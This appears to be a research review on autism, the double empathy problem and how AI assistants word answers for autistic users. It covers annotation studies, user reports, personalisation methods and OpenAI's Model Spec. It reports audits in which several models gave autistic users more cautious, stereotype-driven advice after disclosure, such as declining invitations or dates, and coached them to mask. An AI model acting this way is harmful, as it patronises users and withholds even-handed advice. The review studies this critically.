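Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that the evidence does not yet support the theory. In their view, a psychological theory needs clearly defined concepts, valid measures of those concepts, and data from those measures, and this theory is weak starting with its definitions. Milton wrote loosely of disjuncture and shared understanding without adopting any recognised definition of empathy, and researchers have since confused the double empathy problem with many other ideas. Livingston and colleagues also cite studies in which autistic people had difficulty empathising with each other, and warn that putting the theory into practice too early could harm autistic people.

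The experiments described so far support the complaint that Milton's theory is vague. Remembering what happened to a bear, feeling at ease with a partner and following a stranger's sadness are different things, and a person may do one but not another. It is unclear which of them the theory is about, so supporters can count success at any of them as evidence for it.

*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) answers that the deficit account has the same faults. One review of autism research found 31 different conceptions of empathy. Common measures also rely on non-autistic signs of empathy, such as eye contact, so they may detect autism rather than a lack of empathy. Bollen and van Grunsven reject the idea that a theory must pass quantitative tests to be useful, and point to autistic people's testimony that they understand one another easily. They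 add that the deficit account has damaged how others see autistic people.

They also suggest that some autistic pairs do not get on because autistic people grow up among non-autistic people, absorb their norms, and may mask even with each other. *All the workplace is a stage* (2026) similarly argues that people in offices still judge a conversation by non-autistic norms even when everyone in it is autistic.

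The first reply is fair, but it weakens the deficit account without fixing the problem with Milton's. The point about masking is plausible, but it means no result could count against the theory. If autistic pairs get on well, that supports the theory, and if they don't, masking can explain why. Researchers could avoid this by measuring masking separately and predicting that autistic pairs who mask less will get on better. Crompton, Foster and colleagues recommend including a measure of masking in future experiments.

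The critics are also right that the samples were narrow. Most participants lived in Britain or the United States, spoke fluently and had average or higher IQs. The first chains consisted mostly of women. Nobody knows whether the results would hold for autistic people with an intellectual disability or for those who communicate without speech.

### Outsiders who score a conversation

For annotation, a developer needs to know how outsiders rate different ways of talking, whoever is to blame for misunderstandings. This question is narrower than Milton's, and *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to answering it for autistic speech.

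The researchers used films of 43 five-minute conversations in which two men who had never met got to know each other. Both men were non-autistic in 14 conversations and autistic in 16, and the other 13 were mixed. The researchers recruited 102 non-autistic students and randomly assigned each to watch only one of these three kinds of conversation, without telling them which men were autistic. After each film, the students rated the conversation on scales from 1 to 8.

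| What the students rated | Both non-autistic | Mixed | Both autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own enjoyment of the conversation | 4.83 | 3.90 | 4.17 |
| Smoothness | 5.13 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Awkwardness | 3.79 | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| How much the men told each other about themselves | 5.32 | 4.50 | 4.74 |
| How pleasant the men found it | 5.41 | 4.79 | 4.84 |

Conversations between two non-autistic men got the best average on all ten questionnaire items, and mixed conversations got the worst. The non-autistic pairs scored reliably higher than the mixed pairs on everything in the table except awkwardness, and reliably higher than the autistic pairs on the last two rows. But the students' ratings of mixed and autistic pairs never differed reliably. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the students favoured non-autistic conversation, and weaker evidence that they noticed something wrong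 with mixed conversations in particular.

One result suggested that they did notice a mismatch. They thought non-autistic men revealed much less about themselves to autistic partners than to non-autistic ones. They thought autistic men revealed more to autistic partners, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The men themselves had reported something similar in an earlier study.

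The students also rated each man separately on a four-point scale. They rated the autistic men 0.44 points more awkward than the non-autistic men, 0.29 less likeable, 0.27 less intelligent and 0.15 less trustworthy. They were also less willing to talk to, sit next to or live near the autistic men. The two groups had nearly the same estimated IQ, so the lower intelligence ratings did not reflect a measured difference in ability.

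Jones and colleagues then compared the students' ratings with the men's ratings of one another. The students rated nearly every man less favourably than his conversation partner had, and the gap was larger for autistic men. The students' likeability ratings were 0.57 points lower than the partners' for autistic men and 0.31 points lower for non-autistic men. The students could tell which conversations the men had found smoother or more awkward, but not which ones they had enjoyed more.

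Much of this resembles annotation. The students were outsiders who scored the quality of talk without being given a definition of good talk. The pool was narrow, since 92 of the 102 were women, the average age was 20, and all of them studied at one university. Nobody asked them to judge autism, but a model trained to predict their scores would learn to prefer the non-autistic men, and its makers would have no label in the data from which to discover this. The comparison with the men's own ratings also suggests that an annotator who imagines being the user may mark an answer down more than the person who needed it would.

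The experiments' differences from annotation are just as important. The students saw faces and heard voices, whereas annotators usually read text. The students scored people and whole conversations on different subjects, while an annotator chooses between two answers to one prompt. A blunt answer from an assistant also can't be equated with an autistic person's speech, because some autistic people are very tactful. The published ratings do not show whether the autistic men in the films spoke more bluntly than the others.

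The first of these differences may be decisive. Jones and colleagues note that in earlier research, non-autistic people did not form worse impressions of autistic people when they only read transcripts. The worse impressions seem to have come from expression, voice and movement rather than words. If so, annotators reading text might show no bias against autistic phrasing. But the transcript result only concerns impressions of a speaker. A reader might think equally well of two job applicants and still prefer the softer of two versions of a criticism.

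In an earlier experiment, Crompton, Sharp and colleagues showed two-minute films of conversations to 39 autistic and 39 non-autistic people, who rated the rapport in each out of 500. Autistic pairs scored highest at 364, followed by non-autistic pairs at 332 and mixed pairs at 275, and the two groups of observers gave similar ratings. So non-autistic observers do not always favour non-autistic conversation, and the two groups do not necessarily judge by different standards.

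That ranking may depend on who happened to be in the films, though, because there were only three pairs of each kind. The people filmed also knew whether their partner was autistic, which could have put the autistic pairs at ease. Jones and colleagues had more than four times as many conversations, but their main comparisons did not account for some conversations being livelier than others, although they did account for some students being more generous. This omission makes the gaps look more certain than they are, as does the reverse omission in the study of politeness ratings for emails.

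In *The social self*, Vogeley, Wünsche and Jording (2026) suggest why text might matter so much. They propose that, without being aware of it, non-autistic people send and expect a constant stream of glances, gestures and changes of tone, while autistic people send and expect far fewer. Each group then finds the other's behaviour odd. Writing removes these signals and lets people take in one thing at a time, which may suit many autistic people. But it can also create ambiguity, because a reader has no tone of voice to help interpret "a really strong start".

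### Whether autistic people are literal

The common belief that autistic people are literal combines the claim that they prefer direct speech with the claim that they fail to infer what people imply. Given the soft answer about the job letter, someone who only prefers directness would understand that the letter is not ready and wish the assistant had said so, but someone who missed the implication might send the letter.

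The evidence that autistic people prefer direct speech comes mainly from research on how they get on together. Crompton, Foster and colleagues cite earlier findings that autistic people often speak directly or frankly, which non-autistic people sometimes take as rude and other autistic people welcome. de Marchena and colleagues note that among autistic people it is often polite to ask questions to check one's understanding, but non-autistic people may hear these questions as difficult or as a challenge to their authority. In such cases the non-autistic listener misunderstands, by inferring a meaning the speaker never intended. The story and rapport experiments did not test any of this, because they did not vary how directly people spoke.

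In their review, de Marchena and colleagues do find an average difference in inference. Autistic adults do as well as or better than comparable non-autistic adults at memorising new words and on vocabulary tests that require no context. They tend to do worse at extending a word to a new use, interpreting implied or non-literal meanings, and connecting the themes of a story. The reviewers link this to a preference for literal interpretations, which they also consider an advantage in work such as legal or technical writing.

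It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from general language ability. According to the review, autistic people's difficulty in using context remains after researchers account for this ability. But verbal ability is one of the best predictors of who will understand metaphors, and people who struggle with them often have wider difficulties with language. Researchers who match groups only on IQ could therefore attribute to neurotype a difference that comes from language ability.

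Language ability also varies widely among autistic adults. In long-term studies of people diagnosed as children, 35 to 46 per cent of the adults took a version of a standard autism assessment meant for people who do not yet speak in phrases. Even in a group fluent enough to answer questionnaires about themselves, 46 per cent screened positive for developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning and using language. Others have excellent vocabularies. An average for "autistic adults" therefore includes people who would understand the soft answer easily, people who would misread it and people who could not read it at all.

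The kind of implied meaning also matters. "Can you open the window?" is such a common request that a person can learn it as a set phrase. The reviewers quote an autistic person who had memorised so many idioms and metaphors that they could "instantly translate them". Memory helps less with a new implicature, like the one in Grice's reference for the philosophy student. De Marchena and colleagues treat implied meanings as a single category, so their summary does not establish whether autistic adults have trouble with stock requests, new implicatures or both. An experiment could easily find no difference between autistic and non-autistic adults on stock requests but a large one on new implicatures.

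The soft answer about the letter relies mostly on a new implicature. A person could learn that "you might perhaps want to" usually introduces a criticism, but would still have to infer the verdict.

Someone who answers correctly in an experiment may have needed a lot of effort to do so. Another autistic contributor described reading body language as possible but "much more tiring", because it takes so much more mental effort. Understanding hints may be similar for some people. If a test records only whether they got the meaning right, and not the effort it took, their preference for direct speech might look like mere taste.

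Most tests of inference assume that one reading is correct. *Mutual (Mis)understanding* questions this assumption using relevance theory, a successor to Grice's account. In relevance theory, listeners look for the meaning most worth the effort of working out, given what they think both sides know. When speaker and listener misunderstand each other because they assume different things, the paper treats the failure as mutual, as Milton did. To test this properly, researchers would have to ask autistic and non-autistic people to interpret each other's remarks, and let the speakers decide which interpretations were right.

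## What autistic users report and what changes when they disclose

Many autistic people now use AI assistants to handle the kinds of misunderstanding that psychologists study. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, collected accounts of this from Reddit, X and Tumblr. They searched for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that contained both "ChatGPT" and a word for autism, and found 6,013. They then used GPT-4o-mini to discard posts that were off topic or about someone else, which left 3,984. One researcher read these, removed more posts about other people, and labelled 239 passages that described a benefit and 50 that described a risk.

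| Subject of the passage | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | 239 | |
| Translating between autistic and non-autistic styles | 86 | 36.0% |
| Starting and organising tasks | 58 | 24.3% |
| Exploring or confirming an autistic identity | 50 | 20.9% |
| Emotional support | 45 | 18.8% |
| **Risks** | 50 | |
| Agreement that reinforces false beliefs | 18 | 36.0% |
| Losing one's own voice | 16 | 32.0% |
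| Ethical objections, such as environmental harm | 16 | 32.0% |

The percentages are shares of labelled passages, so they don't show how many autistic people use ChatGPT in any of these ways.

### Translating in both directions

Some users ask ChatGPT to soften what they send. One had contacted a colleague three times in a week and wanted to say so angrily, but ChatGPT turned the draft into a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead. Another used it to "sound less like an AI". Users also ask it whether messages they have received contain sarcasm or a hidden meaning.

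An assistant's skill at softening language therefore helps some people who might dislike it in answers to them. Someone who wants a gentler email to a colleague may still want a blunt verdict on a cover letter. These accounts are a poor guide to which answers the same people would choose as annotators.

Translation can also become a form of masking. One user who came to rely on ChatGPT for every email felt that algorithms were talking to people in their place, and called this "the ultimate masking".

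*TwIPS* (Haroon and Dogar, 2024) used a texting app built on GPT-4 to test help with reading messages separately from help with writing them. The app explains the tone and meaning of incoming messages, predicts how the recipient will react to a draft, and suggests a softer version of any draft it considers blunt. Eight autistic people rated how much they would like to keep each function. The explanations averaged 6.25 out of 7, the predictions 5.88 and the softer rewrites 5.13. With only eight people, this order could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that autistic users may prefer help understanding others to help sounding like them.

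Such help is most clearly needed when a manager softens criticism. Curry, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers*, cite earlier research in which polite criticism left autistic workers unsure how well they were doing, as the soft answer about the job letter might. Curry and colleagues interviewed 11 relatives and support workers of people who were autistic or had intellectual or developmental disabilities. The interviewees' proposals included a tool to turn unclear feedback into something a worker could act on. Curry and colleagues warn that employers could use such tools to monitor workers, and acknowledge that caregivers cannot stand in for the workers.

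### Clear to some users, padded to others

Some users in the posts felt at home with ChatGPT's style, which they described as logical and literal. One joked that "either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI". Identity was the subject of 20.9 per cent of passages, but these also include people who checked their traits against diagnostic criteria or looked for words to describe their experience. The share about ChatGPT's literalness must be smaller, and Ma and colleagues do not report it.

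Other users liked that they could be direct with ChatGPT. One wrote that it "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". An assistant that accepts blunt messages can still give softly worded replies.

Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, asked 11 autistic people to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4 and a disguised human adviser about their own social difficulties at work. The participants preferred the chatbot. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), summarising the study in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, say the participants preferred it for its structured answers, "earnest" tone and convenience.

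A specialist who supports autistic job seekers thought less of the chatbot's advice. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024), a user asked how to make friends, and the chatbot suggested walking up to people and starting to talk. Andrew Begel, one of the researchers, said that autistic people usually don't feel comfortable doing that. According to Wohn and colleagues, the advice often seemed to assume a neurotypical (non-autistic) perspective, and some participants found that the chatbot jumped to wrong conclusions about them.

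So a chatbot's manner can suit autistic users even when its advice does not. Jang and colleagues present the disagreement as a conflict between what users want and what is good for them. Neither the participants' approval nor the specialist's doubts can establish whether the advice was good. To find out, researchers would have to track what happened when people acted on it.

Complaints about padding and vagueness come mostly from other sources. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) describes research by Çarık and colleagues on 61 Reddit communities for neurodivergent people, a term that covers autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and similar conditions. Users there often found LLMs' default answers too neurotypical, and wrote standing instructions stating their neurotype and preferred format. Gupta and Buryi describe the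 style these users disliked as dense and indirect, leaving too much to infer.

In a personal blog post, *Chat feels like the most exhausting neurotypical conversation*, the writer complains of asking a plain question and receiving unwanted reassurance, and wonders why the assistant assumed a hidden intent. The writer blames annotators who vote for socially conventional answers, but does not test this explanation. The writer also does not say whether they are autistic.

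The favourable and unfavourable accounts may both be accurate. Jang and colleagues' participants compared the chatbot with a human adviser, whereas the Reddit users compared an answer with the one they had hoped for. A reply can be patient, well organised and clearer than a colleague's hints, but still put three sentences of reassurance before the verdict. People also used different models over several years, and autistic people differ in what they like.

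Accounts like these can show that an experience exists and why people value or resent it, but they can't show how common it is. Social media posts come from people who write fluently and feel strongly enough to post. Ma and colleagues could not confirm that the writers were autistic or had written the posts without AI. Their search would also have missed an autistic user who complained about ChatGPT's padding without mentioning autism.

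Small interview studies have a similar limit. Even if researchers picked 11 autistic users at random and all 11 agreed, that result would still be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with nearly a quarter of autistic users disagreeing. Real participants volunteer, so the uncertainty is greater.

This research also lacks non-autistic users' answers to the same questions. Non-autistic people may be just as tired of padding, and some annotators in the earlier experiment on human-like replies also found an assistant too friendly. The complaints therefore show a mismatch between some autistic users and their assistants, but not that neurotype explains it.

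### How disclosure changed advice

Some users tell an assistant that they are autistic, hoping for more suitable answers. Wohn and colleagues tested how this disclosure affects the advice users get. They took 12 stereotypes from earlier research, which describe autistic people as introverted, obsessive, dangerous, difficult, weird, unemotional, mean, honest, creative, uninterested in romance, lacking in social skills, and unusually high or low in intelligence. For each stereotype they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. For "introverted", co-workers invite a tired user out for drinks. For "obsessive", the user can suggest a favourite film or try a friend's choice.

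Six models each wrote 20 variations on every dilemma, giving 120 per stereotype and 1,440 in all. Each model answered every variation ten times under each of four conditions. In three conditions, the prompt described the user as having the stereotyped trait, having the opposite trait, or being autistic. The fourth included none of these descriptions. This produced 345,600 responses, which the researchers round to 345,000.

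The two trait conditions were a check on whether the dilemmas worked as intended. In 64 of the 72 combinations of stereotype and model, the advice differed significantly between users with the trait and users with its opposite. Disclosing autism made a significant difference in 36 of the 72. If disclosure had no effect, tests with a 5 per cent error rate would produce only about four significant results. The true number may be somewhat below 36, because the tests treated ten answers to the same dilemma as independent.

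Four stereotypes account for 22 of the 36 shifts.

| Dilemma | Advice that disclosure made more common | Models with a significant shift | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept a social invitation | Decline | 6 of 6 | 0.79 |
| Whether to try something new | Stay with the favourite | 6 of 6 | 0.73 |
| Whether to go on a date | Stay at home | 5 of 6 | 0.40 |
| Whether to confront someone | Let it go | 5 of 6 | 0.20 |

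Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its advice the most. It advised declining the invitation in 892 of 1,200 responses (about 74 per cent) when the user disclosed autism, and in 186 (15.5 per cent) when the user did not. On average across the six models, disclosure made advice to decline about 2.4 times as common. Disclosure made little difference to advice on the dilemmas about honesty, meanness and low intelligence.

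The gap in the table is the difference between the two rates, divided by the larger one:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{undisclosed}}|}{\max(P_{\text{disclosed}},\, P_{\text{undisclosed}})}$$

For Claude 3.5 Haiku the gap is (74.3 − 15.5) / 74.3, or 0.79. The gap is relative, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent gives the same figure, 0.5, as a rise from 40 to 80. The gap also depends on which option the researchers count. If they had counted advice to accept the invitation, the same responses would have given 0.70. The plain percentages are a better guide to what users would notice.

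Wohn and colleagues expected that a model relying on a stereotype would treat an autistic user like a user with the stereotyped trait. They tested whether disclosing autism changed the advice most in the same dilemmas where the trait did. The two sometimes matched, as in the dilemmas about favourites, where the correlation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.60. But the averages for each model ranged from only 0.01 to 0.33, and the dilemmas about dating and confrontation showed no strong match. These stereotypes seem to explain only part of why the models became more cautious.

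One possible reason is that any personal disclosure makes models more cautious. The comparison prompts contained no statement about the user, so a user who mentioned migraines might also have got advice to stay in. A condition in which users disclosed something other than autism would have tested this.

The set-up was also artificial, because the models had to pick one of two options, whereas an assistant would normally discuss both, and because the dilemmas came from researchers and models rather than autistic users. Advising the user to decline is also not always worse, since the user in the original dilemma is already exhausted.

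### What autistic interviewees made of the changes

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65, to find out whether they welcomed the changes. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so. Each participant saw three charts of how disclosure had shifted a model's choices, with the model's explanation for one choice. They then saw three pairs of longer answers written with and without disclosure.

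Autistic participants disagreed about the models' cautious advice. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and feared "really negative effects on the person". Another said the same example "kind of makes sense". A third was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout", while a fourth said, in effect, that the advice "keeps you safe" but does not help "you be you". Some participants found the caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

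Participants softened several of their judgements after reading the models' explanations. One had assumed from a chart that the reasoning was condescending, but saw it more favourably after reading that the model was considering the autistic person's comfort. However, a model's explanation of one answer may not describe what caused the shift across 1,200 answers. Users who see only a considerate explanation may never suspect that the advice would have been different if they had not disclosed their autism.

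Two of the three participants the researchers name as especially critical had never used a language model. Their objections may be sound, but they are based on selected examples rather than experience using an assistant.

Participants agreed more about style. They often liked the answers written after disclosure because they were more specific and gave concrete steps. One said that good advice for autistic users should be direct and concise, and another called the default answers "word vomit". But the answers could be too direct. One reply was so cold that a participant asked the question in the paper's title, which refers to the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*. Another participant found the answers after disclosure "less upbeat" and felt they treated autism as an illness, adding that "little comfort words aren't horrible".

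These participants wanted less padding and vagueness but still wanted some warmth. An annotator with the same tastes might prefer an answer about the job letter that states the verdict plainly and adds a kind word to either the soft answer or the blunt one. If the annotator can choose only between soft and blunt, the label will not record that preference.

Most of the 11 said they would disclose their autism when asking for personal advice, including some who had strongly criticised the examples. The one who would not worried that disclosure might change how the assistant phrased things. Several preferred to describe the traits that mattered to their question.

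### Style and masking in newer models

The six audited models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3) are now out of date. The closest to a repeat on newer models is Gupta and Buryi's test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the chat version of GPT-5. Developers have since released successors to both.

Gupta and Buryi wrote 24 requests and four user profiles, one each for autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD. The models answered each request with no background on the user, with a profile, and with a profile plus four instructions. The instructions were to structure the answer clearly, use small steps, briefly acknowledge the user's experience before giving any advice, and never advise users to hide their traits.

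A profile alone removed most of the hedging. Words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "might" and "could" fell from about two per reply to under 0.5. The tone also became less effusive, although the models used more emojis. With the full instructions, replies were 22 per cent longer on average.

Besides a neurotype, these profiles included how the user liked to communicate and what tone they wanted, and the autistic profile was labeled "Autism-direct". The models may have been following those preferences. The result suggests that users can reduce softening by asking, but it does not show what saying "I am autistic" would do by itself.

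The profiles had almost no effect on advice to mask. Some requests invited such advice. In one, a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" wanted to "act more normal". Two language models scored how strongly each reply encouraged masking, from 0 to 4, and no neurodivergent people judged the replies. Claude averaged 0.56 without a profile and 0.58 with one, while GPT-5 averaged 0.78 without and 0.76 with. The averages fell only when the instructions prohibited such advice, to 0.31 for Claude and 0.50 for GPT-5. The paper gives slightly different final scores in another passage.

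An assistant can therefore write more plainly for an autistic user and still coach them to appear less autistic. This test does not show whether newer models still steer autistic users away from parties and dates, because it did not include those choices.

### How models portray autistic people

Researchers can also study a model's assumptions by having it write both sides of a conversation. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four college students with a group assignment due that afternoon. They labelled a different student autistic in each of four versions and ran each version 30 times. After every conversation, they questioned the two characters who had taken part.

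In answer to a question that did not mention autism, non-autistic characters reported difficulties with their partner in 58 per cent of cases when the partner was autistic and 43 per cent when the partner was not. They also said in 77 per cent of cases that they had treated the autistic character differently because of autism. The autistic characters rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10, and the model often wrote them as grateful for patience and help.

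Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent, with everyone else responsible for making the conversation work. This is closer to the deficit account of autism than to the double empathy problem. Park and colleagues encouraged this portrayal in some of their questions by asking directly whether autism had caused difficulties. The 58 and 43 per cent figures are more convincing because they come from a question that was not leading in this way, although each character already knew who was autistic.

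GPT-4o-mini was also one of the models in the audit. A model that writes autistic characters as easily overwhelmed might well advise an autistic user to skip the drinks, but neither study tested that link.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested beliefs directly with 28 statements about autism, some true and some myths such as "They do not adapt to changes". It compared three models with 178 people and concluded that the models perpetuated myths more than the people did. The scoring may have contributed to this difference. A person counted as believing a myth only if they chose "agree" or "strongly agree", while the models' answers were converted to percentages of agreement. Mild agreement could therefore raise a model's score without raising a person's.

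### Tools that ask non-autistic people to adapt

Autistic people who use ChatGPT to soften their emails are still the ones adapting. Two recent tools train non-autistic people to do some of the adapting.

Haroon, Wigdor and colleagues built a chat program with an AI character who speaks directly and takes words literally (*NeuroBridge*, 2025). The user drafts a message, and the program offers three versions, only one of which suits the character. If the user picks "Is there a way to speed up a vision model on an embedded device?", the character asks whether they want to know if it is possible or want specific methods. The program then explains the ambiguity and suggests a clearer question. Other exercises cover figures of speech, emojis and blunt remarks that the character does not intend to be rude.

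Three autistic students advised on the design and recommended that the character ask what an unclear message meant instead of guessing. Haroon and colleagues left the word "autism" out of their instructions to the language model so that the model's biases would not shape the character.

Twelve non-autistic people tried NeuroBridge and, on average, rated their agreement that it had helped them recognise differences in communication at 5.83 out of 7. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether participants later got on better with autistic people. Most thought the portrayal of autism was accurate. Haroon and colleagues treat this as a warning that people may readily accept whatever an AI shows them about a disability.

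That warning applies to the exercise on indirect requests, because it is unclear how many autistic adults find stock phrases like "Is there a way to...?" difficult. A trainee could finish the exercise expecting every autistic person to take these phrases literally.

*NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) did include a comparison group. Thirty non-autistic adults talked to Alex, a simulated autistic partner whose Friday pizza routine they had disrupted by bringing home Thai food. Half also saw a gauge of Alex's stress, explanations of what Alex might be feeling, and suggestions for what to say.

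Before and after the conversation, participants answered two questions about whether autistic people should be the ones to change. On a seven-point scale, agreement fell by 0.63 among those with coaching and rose by 0.30 among those without, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The coached group also finished in a median of 8 turns, compared with 11 for the uncoached group, perhaps because they could see which messages lowered the gauge. Tang and colleagues last measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the change would last or carry over to a real partner.

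The two tools also teach different ways of responding. NeuroBridge rewards explicit wording, while NeuroWise coaches users to validate Alex's feelings and offer options without pressure. Both could be right, since a technical question and a ruined evening call for different replies. But each tool reflects its designers' view of how autistic people want to be spoken to. NeuroBridge's designers checked their view with three autistic students, while NeuroWise's designers acknowledge that they still need to involve autistic collaborators.

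## Whether assistants should adapt their literalness to each user

If assistants adapted to each user, their developers would not need a single view of how autistic people, or anyone else, want to be spoken to. But an assistant would need to find out what each user wants, which can be hard to infer from a short request.

### Three readings of one request

Suppose a user pastes in a grant application due tomorrow and writes, "Can you look over my draft?" The budget items add up to £4,300, but the stated total is £3,400.

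| How the assistant reads the request | What it answers | How the answer can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly literal: a question about its abilities | "Yes, I can." | The user has to ask again |
| Ordinary: a request for comments | "Don't send it yet. The budget items add up to £4,300, but the total says £3,400. The rest is clear." | The user wanted only the spelling checked, or is too anxious to take in a fault stated so baldly |
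| Inferred wish for reassurance | "This is such a thoughtful application, and you should be proud of it! You might just want to glance at the budget once more." | The user glances at the budget, notices nothing and sends the wrong total |

Each reading is sometimes right. If the user forgot to paste in the draft, "Yes, send it over" is the best answer. If the user submitted the application an hour ago and can't change it, they are much more likely to want reassurance, although the assistant still shouldn't say the budget is correct. In both cases, what has happened to the draft is a better guide to what the user means than any trait of the user.

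An assistant that adapts its literalness to each user should mostly change how plainly it answers, not how literally it interprets requests, since hardly anyone would benefit if it took "Can you summarize this?" as a question about its ability.

### Ways of fitting answers to a user

The simplest policy is to use one default for everybody. It needs no information about the user, but if the default comes from pooled preferences, a minority may almost never get the style it prefers.

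A setting lets users choose a style once, see what they chose and change it back, but the options are hard to describe. "Direct" could mean short, unhedged or harsh, and a user who wants unhedged answers may get ones that are also short and harsh. Two sample answers to the same draft would make the choice clearer than an adjective would. A single setting also applies to every subject, though the same person may want plain comments on a budget and gentle ones on a eulogy.

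A stated request can be more exact, such as "Tell me first whether it's ready to send, then list the mistakes." In Gupta and Buryi's tests, a profile that included the user's preferred style removed most of the hedging, so this method can work. But the user has to know what to ask for and write the request. Someone who takes the third answer in the table at face value doesn't know they missed a warning, so they have no reason to ask for fewer hints. The same problem affects settings.

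Inference from past conversations requires no effort from the user, but the assistant may guess wrong, especially about people with unusual tastes. In the earlier pooling example, 15 per cent of people choose the blunt answer 70 per cent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30 per cent of the time. If an assistant starts from those figures, a new user must choose two more blunt answers than soft ones before they are about as likely as not to belong to the minority. The assistant needs a lead of five blunt answers to be more than 90 per cent sure, which would take a member of the minority 12 or 13 comparisons on average.

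Real conversations are less informative than that, because users seldom compare two answers. They might write "thanks" because the answer helped or because they are polite. Bluntness is also a poor clue, since people who write bluntly may still like gentle replies.

### A reward model with weights for each person

Developers can also build individual tastes into the reward model. Movva and colleagues did this with Community Alignment, which records who made each choice. They changed their earlier formula so that each annotator i has their own weight for a trait:

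$$P(A \text{ chosen by } i) = \sigma(a + b_i z + c\ell), \qquad b_i \sim N(b, s^2)$$

Here z measures how much more of the trait answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in length. The values of a and c are the same for everyone. The personal weights b_i follow a bell curve with average b and standard deviation s, so a large s means people disagree about the trait.

Of all the traits, annotators disagreed most about writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists (s = 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next highest trait). Paragraphs lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points overall, but the model estimated that 18 per cent of annotators preferred them.

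Many of the 18 per cent who prefer paragraphs may not care much. If the weights follow a bell curve with this spread and 18 per cent of them lie above zero, the average weight is about −0.38. Half of the people who prefer paragraphs would then have weights below about 0.18, less than half the strength of the average annotator's preference for lists.

To test whether personal weights help, the researchers fitted a general model to the less active half of the annotators. For each of the others, they adjusted only the weight for paragraphs, starting from the general average and using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations, and then predicted the person's remaining choices. With 16 conversations, prediction improved by up to 1.1 per cent, on the measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers had only a few conversations per person, they got larger gains by picking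 ones where the answers differed most in this trait.

The gain is small partly because only one trait was adjusted, and partly because it is an average over annotators who mostly like lists. People who strongly prefer paragraphs may have gained more. The test measured only how well the model predicted choices. It did not involve training an assistant for each person or asking people whether they liked the result.

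Movva and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn a person's tastes as a whole may predict preferences better. But a developer can't easily see what these methods have learned, which might include the user's politics. Adjusting one named trait at a time lets the developer personalise layout without personalising political slant. The developer could also personalise directness this way, provided the training answers varied in it. Community Alignment's answers were too uniform in style to measure preferences for directness.

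A coarser approach is to train a separate model for each group of people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Everyone rated answers from the same set, all on gender-related subjects. The researchers then used DPO to train versions of seven language models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings had a similar advantage over those trained on conservative participants' ratings.

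The group that supplies the ratings can therefore change a model's behaviour. However, GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and the researchers checked its scores against those of experts, not the groups. Black participants might have found the model trained on their own ratings just as emotionally aware. Agreement within each group was also low (0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings, where 1 is perfect), so a model for a whole group would still fit many of its members badly. The experiment did not test directness.

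### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's guidance has moved further from reading instructions literally. On 29 October 2026, the company published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models must understand people's intentions as well as their instructions.

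In the new version of its Model Spec, OpenAI rejects both extreme readings of the request about the draft. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "follows instructions only literally" and warns that one that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism. OpenAI's example is a user who may regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

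According to Mowshowitz's summary, when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely meanings if it can and ask for clarification as needed. For the grant application, it could say that the draft isn't ready, explain the budget error and offer to correct the spelling too. That answer would serve most users without requiring the model to guess their personality.

The Spec also has new guidance on memory, which lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to another. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and an inferred preference must never override the user's explicit instructions.

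These rules would prevent some obvious mistakes. Suppose a user asks in March for harsh comments on a conference talk, then shares a eulogy in June. A model that had stored "likes harsh feedback" would criticize the eulogy harshly too, which the user probably doesn't want. Under the Spec, the March request applies only to the talk.

OpenAI has also removed most of its detailed style rules, and KIberblick reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. This leaves open how a model should talk to someone whose preferences it doesn't know. With fewer written rules, more of the model's default style may come from training data, which outsiders can't inspect.

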